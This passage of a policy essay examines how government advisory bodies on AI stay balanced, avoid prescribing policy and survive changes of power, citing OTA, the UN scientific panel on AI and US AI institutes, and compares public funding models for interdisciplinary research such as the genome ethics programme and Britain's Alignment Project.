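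- Balance among members, who come from rival parties, states or schools of thought
- Silence on policy, so that the body reports facts and choices without recommending one
- Survival, so that the body keeps working when power changes hands

A government-appointed body can have a politically balanced membership, avoid recommending policy, or last for decades without doing all three. The 9/11 Commission had five Republicans and five Democrats, but it made 41 recommendations and closed in 2004, as planned. Presidents of both parties have kept a science council for decades, but each president picks members to suit his own programme, and the members recommend what they like. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost, has operated since the 1970s without recommending policy, but it has a single director instead of a balanced board.

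### The "fairly balanced" rule

The Federal Advisory Committee Act, the main American rule on balance, requires a committee's membership to be fairly balanced in terms of both the points of view represented and the functions the committee performs. The second requirement weakens the first because the government decides what the committee is for.

In 1982 President Reagan appointed the industrialist J. Peter Grace to lead a survey of government waste. Corporate executives filled nearly all the seats on its executive committee. Anti-hunger groups sued because the survey was examining federal food programmes, but an appeals court ruled against them in 1983. It reasoned that the committee's job was to apply business methods to government, so business executives were suitable members. By the same logic, a president who asks his science council how to win in AI can fill it with people who run AI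 companies.

In 1989 three appeals judges disagreed about how to apply the rule to a federal food safety committee that had no consumer advocates. One thought the committee was balanced, one thought the law gave courts no standard to apply, and one thought the committee was illegal. The committee stayed as it was. An appeals court in San Francisco refused to apply the rule to trade committees in 2008, while one in Boston allowed a challenge over environmental advisers to go ahead in 2020. Even a plaintiff who wins may get little more than a disclaimer on the report, as happened with the policing commission.

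The Act also hasn't stopped new administrations from dismissing their predecessors' advisers. In March 2021 President Biden's head of the Environmental Protection Agency dismissed the members of two science boards, many of whom had joined under Trump. In January 2025 the agency, again under Trump, dismissed the members of the same two boards. Even if each new board is balanced on its own, the advice can still change with every election.

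Commissions that advise only Congress generally fall outside the Act, so their founders write a formula for balance into the bill, as Representative Lieu did with his even split between the parties. Such a formula is easy to check, but it may not balance opinion about AI because the parties are divided internally. Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, both want federal monitoring of AI systems, while Speaker Johnson, another Republican, has resisted quick legislation. A commission of ten people who agree with Hawley and ten who agree with Blumenthal would be evenly split by party but would have no member who favored leaving the monitoring to industry.

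### The Office of Technology Assessment

For more than 20 years, Congress had an advisory office that was balanced between the parties and did not recommend policies. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to have its own experts on science and technology instead of relying on the president's. Six senators and six representatives governed the office, with six members from each party, and the chair alternated between the two chambers with each new Congress. Approving a study took a majority of seven votes, so neither party could do it alone.

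The arrangement took time to work. In the 1970s critics accused Senator Edward Kennedy, an early chairman, of treating the office as an extension of his own staff. John Gibbons, a physicist who directed OTA from 1979 to 1993, made caution office policy. For a typical report, staff consulted an outside panel that included people on opposing sides of the issue. They then set out several options for Congress, with arguments for and against each, without choosing among them. Bruce Bimber's history of the office, *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), explains that this made sense because experts who serve one boss can prosper by pleasing that boss, but OTA had hundreds of bosses who disagreed with one another.

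A report can help one side without recommending anything. In 1984 the congressional Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defense secretary, on Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. Carter concluded that a perfect or nearly perfect defense was too remote a prospect to guide national policy. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. OTA had outside experts review it and kept it in circulation. The paper didn't tell Congress how to vote, but opponents of the plan could quote it to support their case.

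In November 1994 Republicans won both chambers for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut Congress's own spending. The House voted narrowly to keep a smaller Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which required Republican votes. Amo Houghton, a Republican on OTA's board, led the effort. The Senate refused, and the office closed on September 29, 1995. Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the law that created it.

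People who followed the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) explain it in different ways. The official reason was that OTA was slow and that other bodies could do its work. Some of its reports did take two years, long enough for Congress to vote before they arrived. But the General Accounting Office, the obvious substitute, was losing about a quarter of its budget, and it didn't begin regular technology assessments until 2002.

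Another explanation is that closing OTA was a symbolic gesture by a party that planned to cut everyone else's budget and wanted to start with Congress's own. OTA was a whole agency that it could close, and doing so saved about $22 million a year, roughly 1 percent of legislative branch spending. This explains the timing but not why the party chose OTA over other small offices.

Chris Mooney's *The Republican War on Science* (2005) puts more weight on ideology. Conservatives remembered the missile-defence reports, and the new speaker, Newt Gingrich, preferred to hear from scientists directly. Gibbons had left OTA in 1993 to become President Clinton's science adviser, which can't have reassured Republicans who already suspected the office of leaning left. But Republicans supplied the votes that saved OTA in the House, which a party seeking revenge wouldn't have done.

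Bimber's account fits the evidence best. OTA's silence kept it from making many enemies, but it also meant that few members had won anything because of OTA, so few would fight for it. OTA's main customers were committee chairs, who lost power to the party leadership in 1995. The same Republicans also distrusted the Congressional Budget Office, but they installed a new director and kept the office because the rules for passing a budget depend on its estimates.

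Founders of an AI panel could copy that feature. For example, Congress might bar a committee from voting on a major AI bill until the panel had published an assessment of the bill's likely effects. Members would then have a reason to keep the panel even when they disliked its findings, but also a stronger reason to try to control who sat on it.

### US AI bodies after January 2025

Three federal AI bodies have since gone through a change of president, and each had a different legal footing.

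| Body | Who created it | What happened after January 20, 2025 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety and Security Board | The secretary of homeland security, on President Biden's order | The department ended every member's appointment | Apparently defunct |
| National AI Advisory Committee | Congress, by statute | The founding members' three-year terms ran out | Exists in law; apparently inactive |
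| AI Safety Institute | The Commerce Department | The commerce secretary renamed it and changed its mission | Operating as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

The board was the most prominent of the three. Its 22 members included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang, along with civil-rights leaders, academics and elected officials. In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a framework, developed with the board, for using AI safely in power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. On the day Trump took office, he revoked Biden's order, and the department's acting secretary ended the memberships of all its advisory committees. The board lost both its mandate and its members that day, even though it included the heads of the leading companies.

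The National AI Advisory Committee seemed better protected because a statute created it, and a president can't repeal a statute. The Commerce Department appointed its first 27 members in April 2022. But the statute doesn't ensure that seats are filled, and the department appears not to have appointed new members since the original terms expired. For now, the committee is in much the same position as OTA, which also still exists in law. A secretary who wants the committee's advice may revive it.

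The institute survived without a basis in statute. In March 2025, Will Knight reported in *Wired* that new instructions to its research partners no longer mentioned AI safety and fairness and added the aim of reducing "ideological bias". That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name. He asked the center to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and resist foreign regulation that burdened American companies.

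The institute tested models for cyber and biological dangers under Biden, and the center continued that work. Other research questions changed with the president. When the center evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it measured how easily outsiders could hijack them, but also how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives. Both measurements could be accurate, but the center still fails the full test of neutrality because the people in power changed what it studied. The center has also since stopped publishing research, whereas OTA withheld its opinions but still published its evidence.

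Britain's institute survived a change of government more easily. When Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, the new government kept both the staff and the budget. When it renamed the institute, it said the work would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Both parties wanted to know whether AI models were dangerous, and the staff could tell them. Such shared interest may protect a technical body better than a statute does, but it protects only work on questions that each new government also wants answered.

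### The UN panel and the vote on its members

Balance is harder to define for an international body because no obvious formula exists. For the UN's scientific panel on AI, Secretary-General Guterres picked 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the applications, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and they elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's Washington information centre.

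The 40 members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have the maximum of two each. The seats divide among the UN's regional groups as follows, with the United States counted in the Western group.

| Region | Panel seats | Share of seats | Share of UN member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 38% | 15% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% |
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% |
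| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 8% | 12% |

Mexico's representative praised the list's "solid balance", but someone has to decide what the panel should be balanced against, and no scientific method can settle that. The West has more than twice its share of seats if each state counts equally. Measured by computing power, however, the United States is heavily underrepresented. It has 75 percent of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), but together the two countries hold a tenth of the seats.

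The General Assembly would probably have appointed the members without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded one. The list passed by 117 to 2 on February 12, 2026. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 states cast no vote. China, Russia and America's European and Asian allies all voted in favour.

The American delegation called the panel and the Global Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate and wanted the organisation to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, said that the United States would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also objected that the selection had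 not been transparent, the Associated Press reports.

The claim of overreach is hard to reconcile with the panel's mandate, since a panel that may not prescribe policy can't regulate anyone. It applies better to the Dialogue, where governments discuss what to do. The worry about authoritarian influence has some basis. Members from China, Russia and Iran couldn't outvote the rest, but the panel works by consensus, so a few determined members can soften a text, as industry members did on the EU's expert group. The complaint about transparency is also fair, because naming the offices that reviewed the candidates doesn't explain how those offices chose among them.

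Another problem with the procedure is that the General Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so a country could not reject one without withholding support from the other 39. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member, who it said had a management role at a state-owned bank and other ties to Russian institutions.

By November the wide support had narrowed. Russia, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, proposed a resolution on supporting the panel and the Dialogue, and a General Assembly committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports that Brazil, India and China voted in favour and that there were 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47.

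Many of the 57 did not object to the panel itself. The European Union, which had welcomed it in February, saw the draft as an attempt to influence a separate UN process before talks had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates they had already given the panel and the Dialogue. The full assembly was due to consider the text in December. None of this shows that the panel's science had become partisan, but the panel will need states' support when the assembly decides whether to continue it, and one bloc's sponsorship could make that support harder to get.

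### How the preliminary report handled disagreement

The panel's rule is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its mandate also includes documenting both scientific consensus and disagreement. In February the British representative urged members to agree on and publish a procedure for handling differences of opinion. Members had little time, since the panel first met in March and published its preliminary report on July 1, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. A full report is due in 2027.

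The report often handles disagreements between studies well. Its treatment of the economy, for example, helps ministers see what to watch for. It sets out forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1 percent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output, in which workers' share of income falls toward zero. One study it cites found that employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15 percent relative to others, while Danish research found almost no effect. The report also notes that in one large survey most of the disagreement was about how economies would absorb AI, and much less about how fast AI would advance.

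The report doesn't show which points its members disputed or how many members disputed them. A disclaimer says that the text represents a "broad consensus" and that no member necessarily endorses every point. The missing detail matters most for the gravest risks. The report warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks could lead to catastrophe. Its examples of subjects on which the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions don't include loss of human control. A reader can't tell whether all 40 members think the evidence on loss of control is solid or whether some accepted the wording to get the report finished.

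Within days, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden made a similar criticism in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They argued that 40 experts from many fields ought to disagree and that the panel's value lies in showing where they do. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism came from a supporter of the idea. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's equivalent for climate science, states how confident it is in its main findings. The AI panel could do the same and let dissenting members sign short notes.

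Tucker and colleagues also asked how the panel manages money and members' interests. The report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, but gives no amounts or conditions and no declarations of members' interests. The researchers added that these omissions aren't evidence of capture. In September, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. That allegation comes from a single outlet.

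Two passages in the report show why declarations would help. The report states that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75 percent of their new code, citing only a blog post by Google's chief executive. One member, Joëlle Barral, works for Google DeepMind. The report also names GigaChat, a model from the Russian bank Sber, among its examples of open development around the world, and Neznamov has worked for Sber. Nothing suggests that either member wrote those passages, and the list with GigaChat includes models from several other countries. Published declarations, with a note of who drafted each chapter, would let readers check whether members wrote about companies they had ties to.

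The panel's report endorses no treaty or bill, but it makes what are effectively policy recommendations, though ones many readers would agree with. It states that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems and that rules on liability and incident reporting must take account of AI agents. It also argues that banning all access to generative AI for minors would conflict with useful applications in education and health.

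Two other passages are more awkward. The report calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, states and scientists "one promising option", and suggests a fund proposed by the secretary-general may help poorer countries. UN officials coordinated the panel's secretariat and several UN agencies supplied rapporteurs, so even readers who like both ideas may wonder whether UN staff influenced their inclusion.

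At the launch, the co-chairs and the secretary-general were less restrained. Ressa said that the risks to societies, security and "our species" were too high, and Guterres urged leaders to act together without delay, according to a United Nations press release (2026). Guterres is a political leader and is free to call for action, but a co-chair who speaks this way makes it easier for a sceptical government to dismiss the report as advocacy, even if the text is careful.

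### Whether choosing the risks is already political

Some critics think a government-appointed panel can't be neutral however carefully it words its findings, because choosing what to define and what to study is already political. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, points to the UN panel's definition of AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined an AI system in 2019 as one that works toward "human-defined objectives", and changed this in 2023 to "explicit or implicit objectives". The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention anyone's objectives. Salvaggio argues that the panel, in trying to sound neutral, left out the people who build AI, and that this will affect whom governments hold responsible.

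The wording did change, but the rest of the report still describes the developers' role. It says that companies decide what data to train on, which safeguards to use and when to release a model, and it describes AI's persuasiveness as "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio himself quotes a line that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. A legislator who copied only the definition into a bill might leave that point out.

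The objection is stronger when it concerns which risks to study. The panel says it focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, and no measurement can tell a panel what is pressing. Suppose it has room for one more chapter. One candidate is a catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100 million people, or 100,000 deaths on average. The other is a near-certain wave of job losses affecting 50 million people. Let *w* be the harm of losing a job as a fraction of the harm of dying. The job losses are the greater harm if

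50 million × *w* > 100,000,

which means that *w* must be more than 1/500. Better research could correct the number of jobs and the chance of catastrophe, but it can't supply *w*. Members who choose one chapter over the other have made a judgement about value, whether or not they notice.

This shows that a panel can't be free of values, but not that it must be partisan, because neutrality here requires only that the choice not depend on who holds power. A panel fails that test if a different government would have produced a different list. The American center fails it, since its list changed within months of an election.

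The evidence on the UN panel's neutrality is mixed. The panel had "full discretion" over what went into its report, but it is also willing to take on tasks from member states. In February China asked it to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own expertise and infrastructure) as a core issue. The July report has a whole section on unequal capacity. The members may have chosen that subject because the evidence was strong, because many of them come from countries that lack capacity, or because states had asked for it. Outsiders could judge this better if the panel published which topics it considered, which it left out, and why.

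The most obviously political omission is military subjects. States excluded them before the panel had any members, so publishing the panel's reasons would not help. The panel reads the ban as covering chemical and biological misuse of AI in military settings, as well as weapons that choose their own targets. Its report therefore discusses chemical and biological misuse only by private groups. This lets the panel examine a company whose model might help a terrorist, but not a government with a secret weapons programme. Other UN talks aren't filling the gap quickly. 72news.ru reports that the UN has put off discussing rules for AI-based weapons until 2028.

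## What public funding of interdisciplinary research has produced

A panel can only review research that already exists. If few lawyers, economists or psychologists have studied how people supervise AI agents, a panel will have little to read on the subject, no matter who appoints it. Governments can fill such gaps by funding new interdisciplinary research. They have done this in genetics for more than 35 years, so there is a long record to judge.

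### Proposals for AI research programmes

American proposals tend to offer money or computing power for AI research without reserving much for fields outside computer science. Saxena reports that the House package covers federal AI research funding as well as curriculum, teacher-training grants and workforce programmes. The national research resource in the CREATE AI Act has a clearer cost, which the official task force that designed it estimated in 2023 at $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of university research outside medicine, would manage the resource. Researchers in any field could apply, but computing time mostly helps people who train or test models and would be less useful than a salary to a lawyer studying liability.

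In 2019 the University of Pennsylvania gathered engineers, doctors, lawyers and political scientists to advise the National Security Commission on AI. *University of Pennsylvania Input to National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (Kahn and Ruhl, 2020) summarizes the group's ideas, which included interdisciplinary AI fellowships and a large international AI project modelled on the Human Genome Project. Representative Liccardo plans a bill that would let AI companies, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on safety measurements, testing and verification, though this permission would not itself provide funding.

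Kahn and Ruhl liked the genome project because it helped create an American biotechnology industry. The project also funded research on its own consequences, which makes it the closest precedent for a broad programme on AI.

### A fixed share of the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. James Watson, its first director at the NIH, was one of the few who had voted against the Asilomar statement. At a press conference in October 1988, he answered a reporter's question by promising 3 to 5 percent of the budget for studying the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics. Congress had not asked for this, and Juengst (1996) recalls in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* that the members who controlled the NIH's money were surprised and sceptical.

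The Department of Energy, which shared the project, added 3 percent of its genome research money after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing. The NIH share reached 5 percent in 1991, and Congress made that a legal minimum in 1993. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces the NIH programme's growth from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $23 million in 2021. The programme has supported more than 600 projects, according to the *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) from the National Human Genome Research Institute, the part of the NIH that runs it.

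In 1990 the programme invited proposals on nine topics, including discrimination by insurers and employers, privacy, patents, the history of eugenics, and what counts as a disease. Researchers chose their own projects, and outside experts judged them. Few companies would have paid for a history of eugenics, so this money displaced little private spending.

Because the minimum for ethics is a fixed share of the institute's spending on outside research, it rises and falls with that spending. *Director's Update* (Hutter, 2026) gives the institute's 2026 budget as $663.2 million and the president's request for 2027 as $620 million, a cut of about 6.5 percent. If spending on outside research fell in proportion, the minimum for ethics would also fall by about 6.5 percent, even if genetics raised as many ethical concerns as before.

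Other countries copied the model. The Netherlands reserved 4 percent (about €7.6 million) of a €189 million genomics programme in 2001, and Norwegian programmes in biotechnology and nanotechnology have set aside 2 to 5 percent. The European Union introduced its own version in 1994. *Adapt or perish?* (Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij, 2014) describes how "responsible research and innovation" later took over as the label for such work in Europe.

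### What reached clinics and the law

The programme's studies of cystic fibrosis show how this kind of research can change medical practice. Around 1990, geneticists were identifying the mutations that cause the disease, so laboratories could soon test healthy people who might pass it on. Nobody knew how many people wanted the test, or how they would react to the result outside a specialist clinic. The NIH asked for proposals and formed the best into a group of three-year clinical studies. The main professional society for human geneticists urged caution about testing until the studies were complete. In 1997 an NIH consensus panel recommended offering the test to couples expecting or planning a pregnancy.

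A working group that advised the two agencies asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission whether the new disability law stopped employers from screening applicants' genes. The commission first said that the law covered only tests for existing disabilities. After three years of argument, in which researchers funded by the programme took part, it agreed in 1995 that the law covered all genetic testing before employment.

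Insurance reform took longer. A task force of insurers, consumer groups, state regulators and grantees concluded that the only secure protection was to stop basing anyone's health coverage on their medical risks. The Clinton administration included the recommendations in its health bill, which failed. A narrower law in 1996 stopped group health plans from treating a genetic risk as a pre-existing condition in someone who wasn't ill. In 2008 Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which covers health insurance and employment but not life insurance.

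Dolan and colleagues credit the field with contributing to that act, to consent forms and data-sharing rules for genetic studies, and to the evidence behind the Supreme Court's 2013 decision against patents on natural human genes. They are well placed to know, but the programme funds one of the centres they work for. Patients' groups and legislators also campaigned for the 2008 act, and the first bill dates from 1995. The research probably helped supporters make their case, but nobody can say whether Congress would have passed the act without it.

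### Scholarship without a route to decisions

Congress began criticising the programme early. In 1992 the House Committee on Government Operations concluded that the programme was good at supporting research but "had no process" for giving Congress timely and independent policy advice. The committee recommended a federally chartered commission to remedy this, according to Human Genome News' *House Report Recommends Policy Commission for U.S. Human Genome Project* (1992). The Office of Technology Assessment made a similar criticism in 1993. A background paper for the Institute of Medicine later described the programme's "basic flaw" as its lack of authority and of a clear route to policymakers.

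Watson may not have minded. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the working group, reported that he said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". According to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, he also said of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked". These remarks are hard to interpret because Watson enjoyed provoking people, but they fit the suspicion that he wanted the programme for political protection.

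The programme's position within the genome project also ruled out the biggest question, whether the project should go ahead at all. Early grantees left that question unrated when they ranked research priorities, because they thought the project was the wrong body to fund an independent answer. An AI agency whose main job was to promote the industry would be an equally poor sponsor for a study of whether to slow AI development.

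These tensions peaked in 1996, when Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the working group's plan for an anthology on genetics and behaviour, and Andrews resigned, complaining of interference. Collins denied silencing the group but said its independence was limited because it was "not a free-standing commission". He and his counterpart at the Department of Energy then appointed a committee to evaluate the arrangement. NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee* recommended keeping the research grants inside the genome project, where scholars could stay close to the science. It also recommended moving policymaking to a chartered committee under the health secretary, since an agency that maps genes has no obvious authority over health insurance.

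The rest of the working group resigned, and in 1998 the health secretary chartered a committee on genetic testing. According to Dolan and colleagues, Collins may have used the evaluation to get rid of a group he couldn't control, or he may have helped move its policy work to a better place, and both could be true.

Juengst, a philosopher who ran the NIH side of the programme from 1990 to 1994, offers the best defence of it. He calls it an "un-commission", a community of experts who can take their findings to doctors, regulators or legislators in whatever way suits each audience. He thinks the grantees were responsible for most of the practical achievements, while the working group did little as a body. Expert review of proposals also limited officials' influence, and some grantees criticised the genome project itself. A geneticist told him he had seen no other federal science programme fund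 its own critics.

However, Juengst's own examples partly support the critics. Research on discrimination reached the employment commission because somebody wrote to ask about the law. The insurance findings reached the White House in a task force report, which the working group's chair explained to Hillary Clinton at an awards dinner. In both cases, someone had to take the findings to decision-makers. Dolan and colleagues therefore advise funders to decide who will do this, instead of expecting every scholar to produce usable policy.

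Protecting a research budget doesn't guarantee that anyone will do the research. In May 2026 the programme's advisers reported that NHGRI had lost its communications staff and couldn't update its website. They thought the institute urgently needed to tell researchers that it still valued their work and had money for it. NHGRI does plan to renew its open call. Its *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026) would allow one to three years for exploratory projects and up to five for larger ones.

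For AI, the amount set aside would depend as much on the choice of budget as on the percentage. Five percent of the $32 billion a year in the Senate's 2024 roadmap would be $1.6 billion, about 70 times what the genome programme spent in 2021 and probably more than the relevant scholars could use well. Five percent of the much smaller sums Congress has so far considered for federal AI testing would be only a few million dollars. Neither calculation includes the developers' own budgets, whereas most of the genome project's money was public.

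### How mixed proposals fare in open competition

The genome programme set aside money for social scientists and philosophers, who might otherwise have had to compete with laboratory scientists. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) suggests that proposals spanning several fields do worse in open competition. The study covers all 18,476 applications made from 2010 to 2014 to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme, which funds basic research in every academic field.

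Each applicant had to choose from 1,238 research fields and state what percentage of the project belonged to each. Bromham and colleagues, who are biologists, treated the fields like species on an evolutionary tree and borrowed a measure that ecologists use to compare the variety of life in different places. Let *pᵢ* be the share of a proposal in field *i*, *cᵢⱼ* how closely fields *i* and *j* are related (from 0 for unrelated fields to 1 for the same field), and *n* the number of fields. The score is

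(1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ *pᵢ pⱼ cᵢⱼ*) / (1 − 1/*n*).

A proposal in one field scores 0, and one split evenly between two unrelated fields scores 1. A 90–10 split between unrelated fields scores 0.36, so a small philosophy component adds little to an engineering project's score. An even split between two fields with a relatedness of 0.5 scores 0.5.

Higher scores went with lower success. On the line that Bromham and colleagues fitted to the data, the chance of funding for a proposal with score *d* is

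1 / (1 + *e*^(1.355 + 0.403*d*)).

By that estimate, the council would fund about 20.5 percent of proposals in a single field and 14.7 percent of those with the highest possible score for breadth. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for the applicants' main field, the type of university and the number of investigators, and it appeared in nearly every field.

The study doesn't show why broad proposals were less likely to be funded. Reviewers may be biased, or they may know only some of the fields a proposal covers. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, suggests that specialists may be poor judges of how a project plans to combine its fields. But the broad proposals may also have been weaker on average, because it takes time to learn another field's methods, and Bromham and colleagues had no separate measure of quality. Their score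 is based on a project's subject rather than the people doing it, so one historian writing about physics could score higher than a team of five. They studied applications, so the result doesn't show whether the broad projects that were funded produced better or worse research.

An AI programme should judge interdisciplinary proposals against each other, using reviewers who have done such work themselves. These proposals would no longer compete with narrower projects, and reviewers could still reject weak ones.

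### Minerva and military sponsorship

The Pentagon's Minerva Research Initiative is an example of one department funding a field. Defense Secretary Robert Gates, a former university president, started it in 2008 to fund unclassified social science at universities. Researchers studied subjects such as terrorism and the causes of conflict, usually with grants of three to five years. Foundation for Freedom Online's *Former Pentagon Minerva Initiative Researcher Compares Conservative Narratives to Foreign Propaganda*, a hostile account, gives the initial budget as $50 million over five years and cites a 2020 National Academies review for a later figure of $20 million to $22 million a year.

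Some scholars objected to Minerva from the start. Anthropologists had taken part in counterinsurgency in Vietnam, and the Pentagon's Human Terrain System, which sent social scientists to Iraq and Afghanistan with the troops, ended after several of the social scientists were killed. WGBH's *As the War on Terror Winds Down, the Pentagon Cuts Social Science* (2020) distinguishes that programme from Minerva, which was much more academic. In 2008 the American Anthropological Association asked the government to let a civilian agency choose the projects. The NSF ran one joint competition with the Pentagon, but the Pentagon kept control of the main programme.

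A subtler objection was that military money might steer scholars toward the military's questions, even if nobody interfered with their answers. *Pentagon Proposes Cuts to Social Science Research* (Redden, 2020) reports this worry and the reply that Minerva paid for useful research and built relationships between social scientists and the armed forces. Both sides could be right, because researchers can reach honest conclusions about questions the military chose.

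The Pentagon's power over Minerva showed most clearly in how it closed the programme. The first Trump administration proposed ending the funding in 2020, but Minerva survived. In March 2025 the Pentagon announced that it was "scrapping its social science research portfolio", according to a release reproduced in Defence Leaders' *Pentagon Makes Cuts To Prioritise Technologies For Future Battlefield* (2025). It cancelled 91 studies and expected to save about $30 million in the first year. Minerva's website then went offline, along with its reports on finished projects, according to Outside the Beltway's *Pentagon Shutters Research Programs*.

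Nicholas Evans (2025), a philosopher who studies the ethics of military technology, lost three Defense Department projects, including an Army-funded one on AI policy. Nine months after the March announcement, Congress ordered the department's leaders to write a policy for advanced AI. A sponsor that wants its research to remain available after a change of leadership should at least deposit the results in a library it doesn't control.

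### The Alignment Project and two American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute runs one of the largest public funds for AI safety research. Its Alignment Project, which the government launched in July 2025, pays for work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The government offered researchers up to £1 million each and a share of up to £5 million in Amazon computing credits. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects, in eight countries, and a fund of £27 million, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That works out at about £450,000 per project.

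*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports more than 800 applications, so fewer than one in 13 succeeded. The winning projects extend beyond computer science, covering mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, but the fund's question is still mainly technical. Economists and psychologists can help make an AI system follow its instructions, but who should give those instructions is more a question for law and politics. The institute's separate grants for protecting society and infrastructure are much smaller, with 20 awards of up to £200,000, or £4 million at most (UK AI Security Institute, *Strengthening AI Resilience*).

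The Alignment Project's funders include companies whose products the researchers study. OpenAI is giving £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon also contribute, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. Pooling the money in a public fund is safer than having each company pick its own academics, but the people running the fund could still become reluctant to support a project that would embarrass a donor.

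Experts can also have a stake. One of the projects Griffin describes comes from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the fund's advisory board. This doesn't show that he influenced the award. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field this small, so a fund should publish how it handles them.

The grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge the project by its results. The NSF has funded a broader kind of AI research for longer. In May 2023 it announced $20 million, with support from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society. The University of Maryland leads the institute, with George Washington, Morgan State and Cornell universities as partners. Its members include computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists and education researchers. In January 2024 the institute gave about $1.5 million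 in seed money to eight projects by mixed teams.

So far the institute's visible output is mostly papers, teaching and workshops, much like the genome programme's in its first years. In July 2025 the NSF announced another $20 million institute, led by Brown University, to study AI assistants, especially for mental health. It brings computer scientists together with psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. No federal agency is waiting for findings from either institute by a set date.

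### What each way of paying rewards

Governments can also offer prizes. In August 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, finished a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The winning team received $4 million. In the final, the teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The contest worked because the organisers could count successes, which they could not have done for a question such as how much risk of catastrophe a country should accept.

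A government that wants a particular question answered can commission research on it. In the 1990s, the Department of Energy paid for studies of how organisations stored personal genetic information and asked the researchers to draft a model privacy law. They presented the work in 1994, and a Maryland legislator introduced the draft as a bill in spring 1995. Few open grants lead to a bill that quickly, and it helped that the department had asked for a draft law.

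| Method | Example | What it rewards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget share | Genome ethics programme | Long careers spent studying one science | Discourages asking whether the science should go ahead |
| Open call | Alignment Project | Original ideas that reviewers can recognise | Mixed proposals may lose, and nobody has to answer the government's question |
| Prize | DARPA's software contest | Success that judges can measure | Teams need other money until they win |
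| Joint institute | Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society | Several years of work across fields | Partners may divide the money and work separately |
| Commissioned question | Model law on genetic privacy | A usable answer by a deadline | The sponsor chooses the question |

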